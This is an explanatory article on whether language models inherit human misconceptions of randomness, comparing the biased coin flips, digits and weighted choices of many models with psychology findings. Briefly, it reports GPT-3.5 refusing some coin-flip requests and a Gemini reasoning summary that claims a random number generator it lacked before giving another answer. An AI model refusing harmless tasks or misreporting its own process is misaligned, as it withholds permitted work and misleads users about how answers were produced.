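# Do language models inherit human misconceptions of randomness and probability?

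## What do people get wrong about chance, and what would it mean for a model to inherit it?

People misjudge chance in predictable ways, and psychologists have measured these errors since the early 1950s. Most people who try to imitate a coin switch between heads and tails too often. Many expect a streak to end because it has lasted a while (the gambler's fallacy), or think a basketball player who has made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next one (the hot hand belief). Others ignore how common something is when they weigh new evidence (base-rate neglect), or rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone (the conjunction fallacy). A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. That writing includes both people's mistakes about chance and the probability textbooks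 that correct them, so it is not obvious in advance which a model will reproduce.

### Twenty flips of a coin

Here are two series of twenty flips, one invented and one real, with H for heads and T for tails.

Invented: H T H H T T H T H H T H T T T H H T T H

Real: T T T H H H T H T T H H H H H T H T T T

The real series comes from a long record of actual coin tosses, published in 1946. The invented one follows the habits of people who try to write random flips, and it looks more random to most people. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) mentions an experiment in which a new group of people judged human-made strings to be random more often than strings from a random source. Both series above have ten heads and ten tails, so they differ only in order. The invented series switches between heads and tails 12 times and has no run longer than three, while the real one switches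 8 times and has five heads in a row.

Flips of a fair coin are independent draws, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another. After five heads, the chance of a sixth is still one half. Any two neighbouring flips therefore differ with probability one half. Eight flips have seven neighbouring pairs, so they contain 7 × ½ = 3.5 alternations on average. Falk and Konold divide the number of alternations by the number of neighbouring pairs to get an alternation rate, which averages .5 for a fair coin. People produce sequences with a rate of about .6, or 4.2 alternations in eight flips. Of the two series above, the invented one has a rate of .63 and the real one has a rate of .42.

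Real coins come very close to the ideal. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* reports 350,757 flips, with heads coming up 50.0% of the time when the starting side was random. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time. Someone who starts each flip with the side that last came up will therefore get slightly more repeats than expected by chance, whereas people who make up a sequence of flips write too few.

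You can't tell from a single short series whether its maker alternates too often. Every particular series of twenty fair flips has the same probability, one in 1,048,576, and the alternations in twenty flips have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 8 and 12 are both unremarkable. The habit is easier to detect over many flips. In 200 flips, an alternation rate of .6 means about 119 alternations, while a fair coin averages 99.5 and would produce that many only about once in 300 attempts.

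### The human record

Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults had to produce random series. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, and most found that people switched between outcomes more often than chance would (over-alternation). One exception was Ross, who had people stamp an X or an O on cards and concluded that they randomised well. Wagenaar suspected that bored participants had kept using the stamp they were holding, which would cancel the usual bias. He thought close comparison of the experiments was hopeless because they differed in so many ways, including the number of alternatives (2 to 26) and the length of the series (20 to 2,520 items).

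Later results are more consistent. Falk and Konold list average alternation rates between .56 and .63 from studies of production. Studies of judgment, in which people say which finished sequences seem random, mostly give rates near .6 too. In one of these, participants rated sequences of 21 symbols with alternation rates from .10 to 1.00, and the ratings peaked at .60. Still, people's performance on the two kinds of task can differ. Falk and Konold compare this to drawing, since many people cannot draw a scene that they would recognise at once. Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991), in *The perception of randomness*, also note that functional limits affect production, in addition to any errors in people's idea of randomness.

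People who make up coin flips alternate too often, so they produce too few long runs. According to SERP Institute's *Variability and Randomness within Classroom Activities*, a hundred fair flips contain a streak of six or more about 80% of the time, but people faking a hundred flips tend to leave such streaks out, which lets a teacher spot the fakes. *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?* (Farmer, Warren and Hahn, 2017) had 118 people type 200 imaginary flips each. Three of a kind followed by a switch (HHHT or TTTH) appeared about twice as often as four of a kind, though a fair coin produces them equally often in the long run. Participants who said that tails was more likely after a run of heads alternated at the same rate as those who did not. A person can therefore alternate too often without holding that false belief, so too many switches in a model's output would not be enough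 to show that the model has inherited it.

When people make up a series of coin flips, their first flip is already biased. Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014), in *Heads or tails?*, found in several existing data sets that about 80% of respondents start with heads. They first attributed this to the stock phrase "heads or tails", then found that small changes, such as naming tails first in the instructions, could reverse the preference. Their general explanation is that whichever option comes first is easier to reach. The size of the effect is less clear. Van Koevering and Kleinberg, in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, cite 87% heads when the instructions name heads first and 67% when they name tails first, which would mean the preference weakened but did not reverse.

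People favour some numbers over others. YouGov's *Seven is the most random number* reports that a third of Britons pick 7 when choosing from one to ten, and that Britons tend to avoid 1, 2, 9 and 10. The popularity of 7 depends on the range, however. The writer Ian Leslie, in *Catch-up service*, describes a 1976 study by the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka in which 28% of 558 people chose 7 from the range 0 to 9, but only 17% of another group chose it from 6 to 15. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found that adults favour small numbers when they produce a series of random digits.

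Most discussions of why people do this start from the representativeness heuristic, which *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes as judging how probable something is by how much it resembles its source. For example, people think the coin tosses H T H T T H are more likely than H H H T T T, which looks too orderly, or H H H H T H, which has too many heads, although a fair coin produces each sequence with probability 1/64. People expect even a short sequence to reflect the coin's long-run behavior, and a sequence that does so in every part has to switch between heads and tails more often than chance would produce.

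The same expectation underlies the law of small numbers, Tversky and Kahneman's mocking name for the exaggerated belief that a small sample will reflect the population it comes from. They asked 95 undergraduates whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Fifty-three said the two would have about the same number. In fact, the small hospital would average about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25, because the share of boys varies more when there are fewer births.

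These are group averages, and individuals vary a good deal. Falk and Konold note that a minority of participants usually errs the other way and repeats too often. In two coin-flip experiments by Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, 2018), fewer than half of the participants seemed to hold the gambler's fallacy at all, though it was far more common than the opposite error.

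Not everyone accepts that the human habit is simply a mistake. Hahn and Warren proposed in 2009 that people see chance through a short window of memory that slides along a finite series. In twenty fair flips, HHHT turns up at least once about 75% of the time and HHHH only about 48%, because occurrences of HHHH can overlap and so come in clumps. Five heads in a row, for example, contain two of them. Someone who remembers only whether a pattern ever appeared would be right to think HHHH is rarer. Farmer and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that watching real flips in long stretches should help more than watching the same flips in short ones, and it did. The ratio of unbroken to broken runs, which should be 1, rose by .35, to .77, among people who watched 200 flips in two blocks of 100, but by only .05, to .45, among those who watched them in blocks of five.

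Falk and Konold have another explanation, that a sequence feels random when people try and fail to find a short description of it. Other researchers blame boredom or limited memory. A language model doesn't get bored, and it isn't limited to remembering about four items, since it computes each flip from text that includes all the flips it has just written. If a model over-alternates anyway, the cause must be something else, and human writing is the obvious candidate.

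### How a language model draws an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

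The last step is a random draw, but it works as a fair coin flip only if "Heads" and "Tails" have equal scores. Suppose that these are the only two possible tokens after the request "Flip a coin", and that "Heads" has a score of 2 and "Tails" a score of 0. At temperature 1, the probability of heads is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. At temperature 0.5 it is 98%, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the highest score, so every flip is heads. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the probability to 79%, and further increases bring it closer to 50% without ever reaching it. In practice, the temperature can only be raised so far, because thousands of irrelevant tokens also become more likely. Van Koevering and Kleinberg, who tested models from 2023 and 2024, stopped at 1.5 because above it the output became random text in which they could not find a flip.

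A model that gives heads and tails equal odds on a single flip can still produce a series of flips that aren't independent. Suppose that after each H the model scores T higher than H by 0.4, and after each T it scores H higher by the same amount. At temperature 1 it alternates 60% of the time, as people do. At temperature 0.5 it alternates 69% of the time, and at temperature 0 it alternates every time. Comparing a model's alternation rate with the human rate therefore means little unless the temperature is given.

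Two models with the same name can also differ in training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions, please raters or reason, and this may change the probability it gives to heads. Comparing a model before and after post-training is one way to find out which stage introduced an error. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which moves the random choice from the answer to the reasoning. Once a model has written "I'll go with tails" there, the final token is close to certain.

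The way an experimenter asks for random values also matters. An experimenter can make independent calls, which are separate requests for one value each, or use batch generation, which asks for many values in one response, so that each can depend on those before it. Independent calls cannot over-alternate, because the model can't see its earlier answers, but their odds can be badly off. Batch generation can get both the odds and independence wrong, or only independence. For example, H T H T H T is exactly half heads, but anyone can predict the next flip. The two methods need different human benchmarks, because independent calls resemble a survey that puts one question to a thousand people, as YouGov did, while batch generation resembles the laboratory task in which one person writes a long series.

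### Four tests of inheritance

A model has inherited a human error if its own error goes in the same direction, is of similar size, has the same triggers, and comes from human text.

The direction of a model's bias is the easiest to compare with people's. An alternation rate above .5 matches the average person, and a rate below it matches only the minority who repeat too often. The size of the bias is harder to compare, partly because of temperature and partly because many of the human figures describe groups rather than individuals. For example, 80% of respondents begin with heads, but each was asked only once, so the figure doesn't show what one person would do if asked a hundred times. That person might well begin with heads every time. A model that returns heads in a hundred independent calls is therefore a poor match for a population, though it may be a fair match for one person.

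Changing the conditions that affect a human error helps to show whether a model shares the error or matches it by coincidence. People start with heads less often when the instructions name tails first, choose 7 less often when the range is 6 to 15, and alternate less after watching a long stretch of real flips. If a model's results match people's under standard wording but don't change under these conditions, or change in the opposite direction, the match probably has some other cause.

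The hardest part of showing inheritance is establishing that the model's error came from human text. People certainly write their errors down, including researchers who study randomness. Falk and Konold describe a 1962 experiment in which participants saw a supposedly random series of 49 symbols. Its alternation rate was .81, which a fair coin would reach less than once in 100,000 attempts, and Falk and Konold suspect that the experimenter made the series up as a good example of randomness. A model could learn the error from such examples, but finding them in the training text would show only that it had the opportunity. Training a second model without them and checking whether the error goes away would give stronger evidence, but doing this with a large model is expensive.

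Van Koevering and Kleinberg distinguish three outcomes: a model may behave like people, come closer to chance than people do, or stray further from it. Among models that stray further, one that alternates 90% of the time exaggerates the human error, while one that alternates 20% of the time makes an error that people on average do not make. Neither can serve as a fair coin, but the first is a better stand-in for human subjects because its error is at least in the same direction as theirs. The outcome can also differ from one error to the next within a single model, which might alternate flips at the human rate and still give the right answer about the two hospitals, because that answer has been in print for more than fifty years.

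## Do the random sequences that models write look like human ones?

Language models that can see the values they have already written tend to avoid repeating them, as people do, but many avoid repeats much more than people do. Most of the models from 2023 and 2024 in one study did this when they wrote coin flips, and most of the reasoning models in a November 2026 test did it when they chose between two letters. But one model from 2024 wrote flips that were harder to predict than people's, and one of the newest models repeats itself too often.

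### Coin flips from six older models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg made the most detailed comparison with people, first published in 2024 and since expanded. They asked six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5) to "Flip 20 coins" or "Flip 20 fair coins", at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. These models are now old, and the prompts did not ask for reasoning. The researchers cut each batch-generated series into overlapping stretches of eight flips, because earlier studies of people had reported their results that way.

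Over 94% of the models' coin-flip series began with heads, compared with about 80% for people. Raising the temperature made little difference. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4 still began with heads 89% of the time, and Llama 3 did so every time. Llama 3 began 638 of 655 series with HTHH, which a fair coin does once in 16 attempts on average.

Most of the models also balanced heads and tails too evenly. A fair coin gives exactly four heads in eight flips only 27% of the time. People write too many of these balanced stretches, and the models wrote even more. At temperature 1.5, GPT-4 wrote one series, HTHHTTHTTHHTTTHHTHHT, that a person could easily have made up. It has exactly ten heads, 11 switches and no run longer than three.

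On average, though, the models switched more often than people do. Eight fair flips contain 3.5 alternations on average, and eight flips made up by a person contain about 4.2. Most of the models averaged around 5, an alternation rate of .71, even at high temperatures. Those temperatures allow a fairer comparison than temperature 0, at which GPT-4 often alternated perfectly, as any model with a slight bias toward switching would. The gap was smaller in a later run at temperature 1, in which the models wrote the flips as letters separated by spaces. In that run, GPT-4 had a rate of .68, and small versions of the two Llama models had rates of .65, just above the .56 to .63 found in studies of people.

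The models wrote few long runs because they switched so often between heads and tails. Three fair coin flips come up all heads one time in eight, but the models rarely wrote HHH. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote too many runs of two and still too few longer ones.

Not every model's probabilities fit the gambler's fallacy, although the sequences seem to show it. In a separate test, Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave the models short histories of flips and recorded the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. GPT-4 gave heads a probability of about .001 after either one H or four in a row, so the length of the streak made no difference. Llama 3 rarely writes four heads in a row, but its probability of heads rose from .49 after one H to .74 after four.

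GPT-3.5 behaved differently from the other five models. At low temperatures it favoured tails, which people usually don't. At higher temperatures it wrote a wider range of run lengths, including some of five or more, and in this respect it resembled people more than the other models did. However, at temperatures of 0.5 and above, 72% to 81% of its replies contained too few flips to analyse, and some of these were refusals to flip a coin, so the resemblance is based on a minority of its replies.

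### How well a regression predicts the eighth flip

Alternation rates capture only one kind of pattern. A broader test is whether seven flips help to predict the eighth. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a regression to each model's output, using the seven flips and summaries of them, such as how often they alternated and how many runs of each length they contained. The regression predicts a number between tails (0) and heads (1), and its error is the average squared difference between this number and the actual flip. For a fair coin, the best prediction is .5, which is off by .5 whichever side comes up, so the error is .5² = .25.

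The best predictions of human flips have a mean squared error slightly above .24. This is close to the .25 expected for a fair coin, but it is also about what the human alternation rate would produce. If someone switches 60% of the time, the best prediction gives a switch a probability of .6. The squared error is then .4² = .16 in 60% of cases and .6² = .36 in the other 40%, which averages .24.

Most of the models were easier to predict than people. The prediction errors for these models were well below .25 at low temperatures and rarely came close to it at high ones. Llama 3's error was .149, the same as for a writer who switched about 82% of the time. Llama 3.1 was harder to predict than people, with an error of .248, and GPT-3.5 matched people at higher temperatures.

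This comparison probably overstates how unpredictable a person's flips are. The human figure comes from the pooled flips of many participants with different habits, while each model's regression used only that model's output at one temperature. A regression fitted to one person's flips might have an error below .24. Still, most of these models would have been a poor choice for anyone who wanted unpredictable flips from a single source.

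### Random digits

Sequences of digits can depart from chance in more ways than sequences of coin flips can. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, adapted the instructions from an earlier experiment with 37 people and collected 10,000 series of digits from GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each digit was followed by the same digit or by one of its neighbours.

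| Next digit | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | .100 | .076 | .001 |
| One higher | .090 | .154 | .063 |
| One lower | .090 | .169 | .078 |

A random sequence of 300 digits has about 30 immediate repeats. People's sequences have about 23 and GPT-3.5's usually had none, so the model deviated from chance in the same direction as people, but by about four times as much. People also count up or down, as in 3 4 or 8 7, far more often than would happen by chance, whereas GPT-3.5 did so less often than chance. A psychologist who used the model in place of human participants would therefore have wrongly concluded that people avoid counting.

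Harrison tested only one model, with its default settings, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that an aversion to repeats can depend on the task as well as the model, since an earlier release of GPT-3.5 wrote long runs in its coin flips for Van Koevering and Kleinberg.

A comparison of several versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that base and post-trained models differ in how often they repeat numbers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ten fair draws most often include three repeats, and they are all different only about once in 650 tries (11!/11¹⁰). Three repeats was also the most common result for the base models, while every post-trained version most often produced none.

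Avoiding repeats can make a model look more random than it is. If the ten numbers in each series are all different, each number appears about equally often over many series. Three of the four post-trained versions of the larger model had more even totals than its base model, so a test that only counted how often each number appeared would have ranked them as more random, although the base model was closer to independent draws. The base model was trained only to predict text, much of it human, yet it was the one that repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that models inherit the bias from human text.

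*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of a model's earlier output was included in its prompt. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in 2025, for one digit at a time. When the prompt listed all the digits so far, each digit came up about equally often, and the series was fairly close to independent draws. Digits up to about ten draws apart were still slightly negatively correlated, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to move away from recent values. Drawing numbered balls from a bag without replacing them has a similar effect, because removing each ball makes the others more likely to be drawn next.

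The results were much worse when the prompt gave only the latest digit. The model then alternated between a low digit (1 or 2) and 7, so its next digit was easy to guess. Evidently the longer history helped the model keep the totals even, though it came with the bias against recent digits.

Batch generation has a different problem with long series. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 digits in one reply, models often gave the wrong number of digits, and some output from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the same values every ten digits. Such a series can contain each digit equally often and still be completely predictable after the first ten. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) similarly found in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* that batches drifted further from the requested distribution once they exceeded 1,000 values. People also make mistakes when they write long series, but they don't usually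 repeat the same block of ten digits.

### Reasoning models that can see their earlier choices

Newer models don't necessarily do better. In an informal test, japancolorado, a user of the forum LessWrong, told several 2025 versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to flip a coin and then wrote "again". They all answered heads first and tails second, which happens one time in four with a fair coin, and they did the same in new chats.

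The economist Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran a much larger test on six reasoning models that were current in November 2026. Three have weights that anyone can download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt asked the model to choose between two letters, such as J and F, with a stated probability for each. Every model made ten choices in a row, reasoning before each one, and the prompt listed its earlier choices in order.

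At even odds, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time, or about seven to nine times out of a possible nine in each series of ten choices. A fair coin would average 4.5 switches, and people imitating one would average about 5.4. Foster's prompt doesn't mention coins or randomness, so the tasks aren't identical, but the difference is large. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched only 41% of the time, and in 26 of its 48 series it chose the letter named in the instruction eight or nine times out of ten.

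The totals were even more regular than the switching. All 48 of Gemma 4's series contained exactly five of each letter, and so did 46 of Qwen3.8's. Ten choices between two letters can produce 1,024 different sequences, of which 252 contain five of each letter. If the choices are independent and the odds are even, all these sequences are equally likely, so about 24.6% of series, or 12 of 48, should split evenly. The chance that all 48 would is less than one in 10²⁹.

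Only the results at uneven odds can show whether a model was keeping count, because at even odds perfect alternation would automatically produce five of each letter. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 series, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent choices would do so with probability 120 × (⅓)³ × (⅔)⁷, or 26%, which is again about 12 series in 48. At uneven odds, these two models also almost never chose the less likely letter first. They appear to have treated the stated probability as a quota to fill by the end of the series.

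The other four models hardly used their history when the odds were uneven. Across all the uneven odds Foster tested, the three commercial models chose the less likely letter only 47 times in 2,880 decisions, when about 500 would be expected. Nemotron was nearly as one-sided. So the same model can alternate almost perfectly at even odds but almost never switch at uneven ones.

At even odds, most of the models came closer to the right totals when they could see their history. Across the five that alternated, how often they chose the named letter ranged from 37% to 94% without the history and from 49% to 55% with it. But these models balanced their totals by making each choice depend on the last, so an opponent who noticed the alternation could guess most of their moves.

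People also judge sequences with uneven totals to be less random. The best account of human judgments in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) combines a penalty for unequal numbers of heads and tails with a preferred alternation rate. The models in Foster's test also tended to produce balanced totals, but most had alternation rates far above the .60 that people judged most random. Their quotas may have been so exact because they had a written list, whereas a person has to remember how many times each letter has come up.

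These results may not hold for every current model, because Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are smaller, cheaper members of their families. Larger ones might not try to balance choices that should be independent. But Foster's models were recent and were allowed to reason, so neither age nor a lack of reasoning can explain their alternation.

### When the wording changes

Naming tails before heads makes people less likely to begin with heads, but it had the opposite effect on most of the models Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested. At temperature 1.5, the share of series beginning with heads rose from 47% to 91% for Qwen 2.5 and from 50% to 80% for Llama 3. It also rose for GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and it barely changed for Llama 3.1. Only GPT-3.5 showed a clear drop like the human one, from 76% to 50%. A preference for the option named first may explain the human result, but it can't explain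 why most of the models began with heads more often.

Over-alternation persisted across eight descriptions of the random process, from coin flips to the assignment of patients in a trial. But when the small Llama 3 had to write its flips without spaces, its alternation rate fell from .65 to .38, so it went from switching too often to repeating too often. Studies of human randomness give no reason to expect the same change in a person who stops leaving spaces.

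The choice of symbols has a large effect too. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) had 25 open-weight models write random series of two symbols, then ran the series through a standard set of randomness tests. With 0 and 1, an average of 74% of the series passed a given test, compared with 46% for other pairs, such as "car" and "sun". The researchers suggest this is because models have seen many more strings of 0s and 1s in training. With most other pairs, one symbol was at least twice as likely as the other at more than three quarters of the steps, so random sampling had little influence on which symbol came next.

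Other words in the prompt can also shift the results. Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026), in *Prompting Luck*, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as a slot machine with numbers on its reels, and compared spins that shared a history with spins that didn't. Sharing a history changed the lengths of runs and other patterns. Calling 10 a lucky number raised its share of the output from averages of 8.8% or less to between 15% and 16%, with or without a shared history. Mentioning 10 o'clock had no such effect. People might well respond to a lucky number in a similar way, so an effect of wording doesn't always mean that a model's sequences are unlike human ones.

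Models also differ from one another in ways that a common human habit would not predict. Richardeau and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 237 set-ups, which combined the 25 models with different temperatures, system prompts and other settings. Given 32 series from one set-up, the classifier identified it 77% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for guessing. This doesn't rule out a shared human influence, since individual people have their own habits too. But many of the set-ups used the same model and differed only in temperature or system prompt, so what the model learned from human text can't by itself explain the differences between them.

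## Can a model make a single random choice with stated odds?

Most language models can't do this unless they have a tool that supplies random numbers. When a prompt tells them to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, many choose A nearly every time, although they can state the odds correctly. People tend to err in the other direction, by continuing to choose the less likely option in tasks where they would do better to ignore it.

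### Testing one choice at a time

A single answer can't show whether a model follows the stated odds, because either answer is possible. Researchers therefore send the same prompt hundreds of times in independent calls and compare each answer's share with its stated odds.

Random draws rarely match a target exactly, so researchers also need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. For choices among a few options, they usually use a chi-square test, which squares the difference between each option's actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and 100 calls return 80 As and 20 Bs. Chi-square is then (80 − 70)²/70 + (20 − 30)²/30 = 1.43 + 3.33 = 4.76. Draws with the right odds would give a value at least this high about 3% of the time, so the result fails at a 5% threshold but passes at 1%. A model that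 answered A all 100 times would have a chi-square of 42.9, far above the 1% threshold of 6.6.

For values on a continuous scale, researchers use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the actual and expected shares of values below each point and finds where they differ most. If a model draws evenly between 0 and 1, for example, about half of its numbers should be below .5 and about a tenth below .1. When the test compares 1,000 values from a model with 1,000 from a reliable source, the model fails at the 1% threshold if the largest difference is more than about 7 percentage points.

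Zhao, Du and Wang applied both tests in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions, including a biased coin and the bell curve. In batch generation, the median model passed for one distribution, and the best, GPT-4o, passed for six. In independent calls, Llama 4 Scout passed only for the coin, which had a 70% chance of landing on one side, and the other 10 models passed for none. Eight of those 10 missed the coin's target by about 30 percentage points, which is what would happen if they chose the more likely side almost every time. The pass rates for independent calls were the same at thresholds of 5% and 0.5%.

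The few passes in batch generation don't show that the values were independent, because both tests ignore the order in which they were generated. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where independent calls missed the target by a wide margin and values within a batch depended on one another.

Zhao and colleagues split the error in independent calls into a fixed bias and sampling noise. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of calls. If a model answers A with the correct probability of 70%, the share of As typically misses 70% by √(.7 × .3/N), which is 4.6 percentage points after 100 calls and 1.4 after 1,000. If a prompt instead leads the model to answer A 95% of the time, the share approaches 95% as N grows, which leaves an error of 25 points.

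With enough calls, a model with even a tiny bias fails the chi-square test. Over 350,757 flips, the real coins mentioned earlier landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, which gives a chi-square of about 90. So the size of a model's error matters more than whether it passes, and most errors in this section are far larger than the coins' 0.8 percentage points.

### Favourite numbers

When asked to choose among equally likely options, models usually pick one too often. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 independent calls to each of several reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. A fair source would produce counts this uneven less than once in 10²³⁰ attempts. The most frequent choice was often 7, or 42 when the range was wider.

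*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured such preferences in GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers without separate reasoning. Over 200 calls, it chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 in 97% of its answers. A third of Britons also choose 7, so GPT-4o picks this human favourite about three times as often as they do. From the range 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

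The five other model families that Jang and colleagues tested each preferred a different number from 1 to 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the preference for 7 as a human bias, but also cites a version of Llama 2 that, for the range 1 to 10, gave 5 a probability of over 60%. If models simply copied the most popular human answer, they would agree more than this.

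The order of the options can also matter. Gu and colleagues listed five actions as left, right, up, down and fire, and the models tended to choose "up". When "up" and "down" were moved to the front of the list, the models tended to choose "left" and "right". The favourites were in the third or fourth position in both lists, whereas people flipping imaginary coins tend to favour whichever side comes to mind first.

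Raising the temperature makes the choices somewhat more even, but not enough. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 10, and none produced values that passed their tests. At the highest settings, the models often failed to answer in the required form.

Jang and colleagues' measurements help to explain why. On some prompts, GPT-4o's top answer scored at least 14 points higher than the next one. The software divides these scores by the temperature, then converts them into probabilities. For two tokens to have 70/30 odds, the gap divided by the temperature must equal ln(.7/.3), or about .85, so a gap of 14 requires a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, at which the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 calls. No single temperature would work for every prompt anyway, since the gaps ranged from 3.75 to more than 16.

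### A small change in the odds

When asked to choose with stated odds, models in most cases just give the likelier option. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, and made 100 independent calls at each probability. When the stated probability was 45%, only 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were 1. At 49%, the models still answered 0 nearly every time, and just above 50% they switched to 1. Doubling Gemini's temperature from 1 to 2 made almost no difference.

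Other preferences decided the answer only when the odds were exactly 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose "sun" over "moon", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred "moon". Yang and Zhang found no stronger preferences than Gemini's, but when they lowered the probability of its favourite words to 49%, it stopped choosing them altogether.

With three options, the pattern was less regular. In one version, the probabilities were 50% for 0, 40% for 1 and 10% for 2. Some models always chose 0, and others never did, even though it was the most likely option.

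Yang and Zhang also let the models give several answers in one reply. The first answer followed the usual pattern, but the second often compensated for it. At a probability of 49%, a model that began with 0 usually wrote 1 next. With ten answers and a probability of 15%, most models typically wrote exactly one 1, a result that independent draws would produce 35% of the time. The average therefore moved closer to the target, but the tenth answer was still far too predictable to use on its own as a random choice.

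### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Foster also tested single choices, each in a new conversation, using the same six models from 2026 as in the earlier series. The nine stated probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. Foster varied the letters and their order to separate the effect of the odds from preferences for particular letters or positions.

When the models reasoned first and the odds were uneven, they chose the less likely letter in only 52 of 14,400 replies. If they had followed the stated odds, they would have chosen it about 2,500 times. Nemotron gave 46 of the 52 replies and GPT-6 Luna gave the other 6. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter every time.

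Foster also had the three open-weight models answer without reasoning. The table shows how often, at temperature 1, they chose the letter whose probability the prompt gave first.

| Stated probability | Gemma 4, at once | Nemotron, at once | Qwen3.8, at once | Qwen3.8, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 56% | 18% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 69% | 21% | 0% |
| 33% | 0% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
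| 50% | 75% | 81% | 66% | 77% |
| 67% | 100% | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| 99% | 100% | 89% | 97% | 100% |

Gemma 4 behaved the same way with or without reasoning. Nemotron favoured the letter named in the instruction even when its stated probability was only 1%. Qwen3.8 came closest to the stated odds, within a few points at 10%, 25%, 33%, 90% and 99%. Reasoning removed nearly all of the variation in Qwen3.8's choices and doubled its average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points, whereas thinking for longer reduces most mistakes about probability in both people and models.

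At even odds, an average close to 50% can hide a position bias. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the named letter in 51% of its replies overall, but in 35% when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when it came second. The model favoured the second letter about two to one in both cases, and Foster's balanced design cancelled out the bias in the average.

### Describing the odds without following them

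The knowing-doing gap is the difference between describing a distribution correctly and choosing according to it. Researchers had already used the term for AI agents that work out a good action and then fail to take it. Gu and colleagues suggest that, when making a random choice, a model may be able to state the right odds but have no way to follow them.

Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ability to describe a distribution with its ability to sample from it. They told it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the odds, it switched to B, so the stated odds did affect its choice. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

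They also tried eight prompts that asked for one random choice at a time. Some of these warned the model about its bias, gave examples or told it to reason step by step. Averaged over five distributions, between 43% and 52% of the answers would have had to change to match the target. For two prompts that asked for the whole distribution in one reply, 3% would have had to change.

This comparison overstates the model's knowledge, since the prompt gave the odds and the model only had to repeat them. Yang and Zhang's gene problem is a better test. Biologists measure how active a gene is by counting fragments of genetic material, called reads, that match it. In the problem, 1,000 reads match only gene A, 1,500 match only gene B, and one more matches both equally well. The model has to assign this read to one of the genes so that the final totals reflect their true activity. It should therefore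 choose A with probability 1,000/2,500, or 40%. All five models they tested worked this out but almost always chose B.

The models' written reasoning shows some of the ways this happens. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that each digit had a one in ten chance, picked 7 and called the choice "random enough". In another, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described a random number generator that had produced a 3. The model had no such generator, and its final answer was 8.

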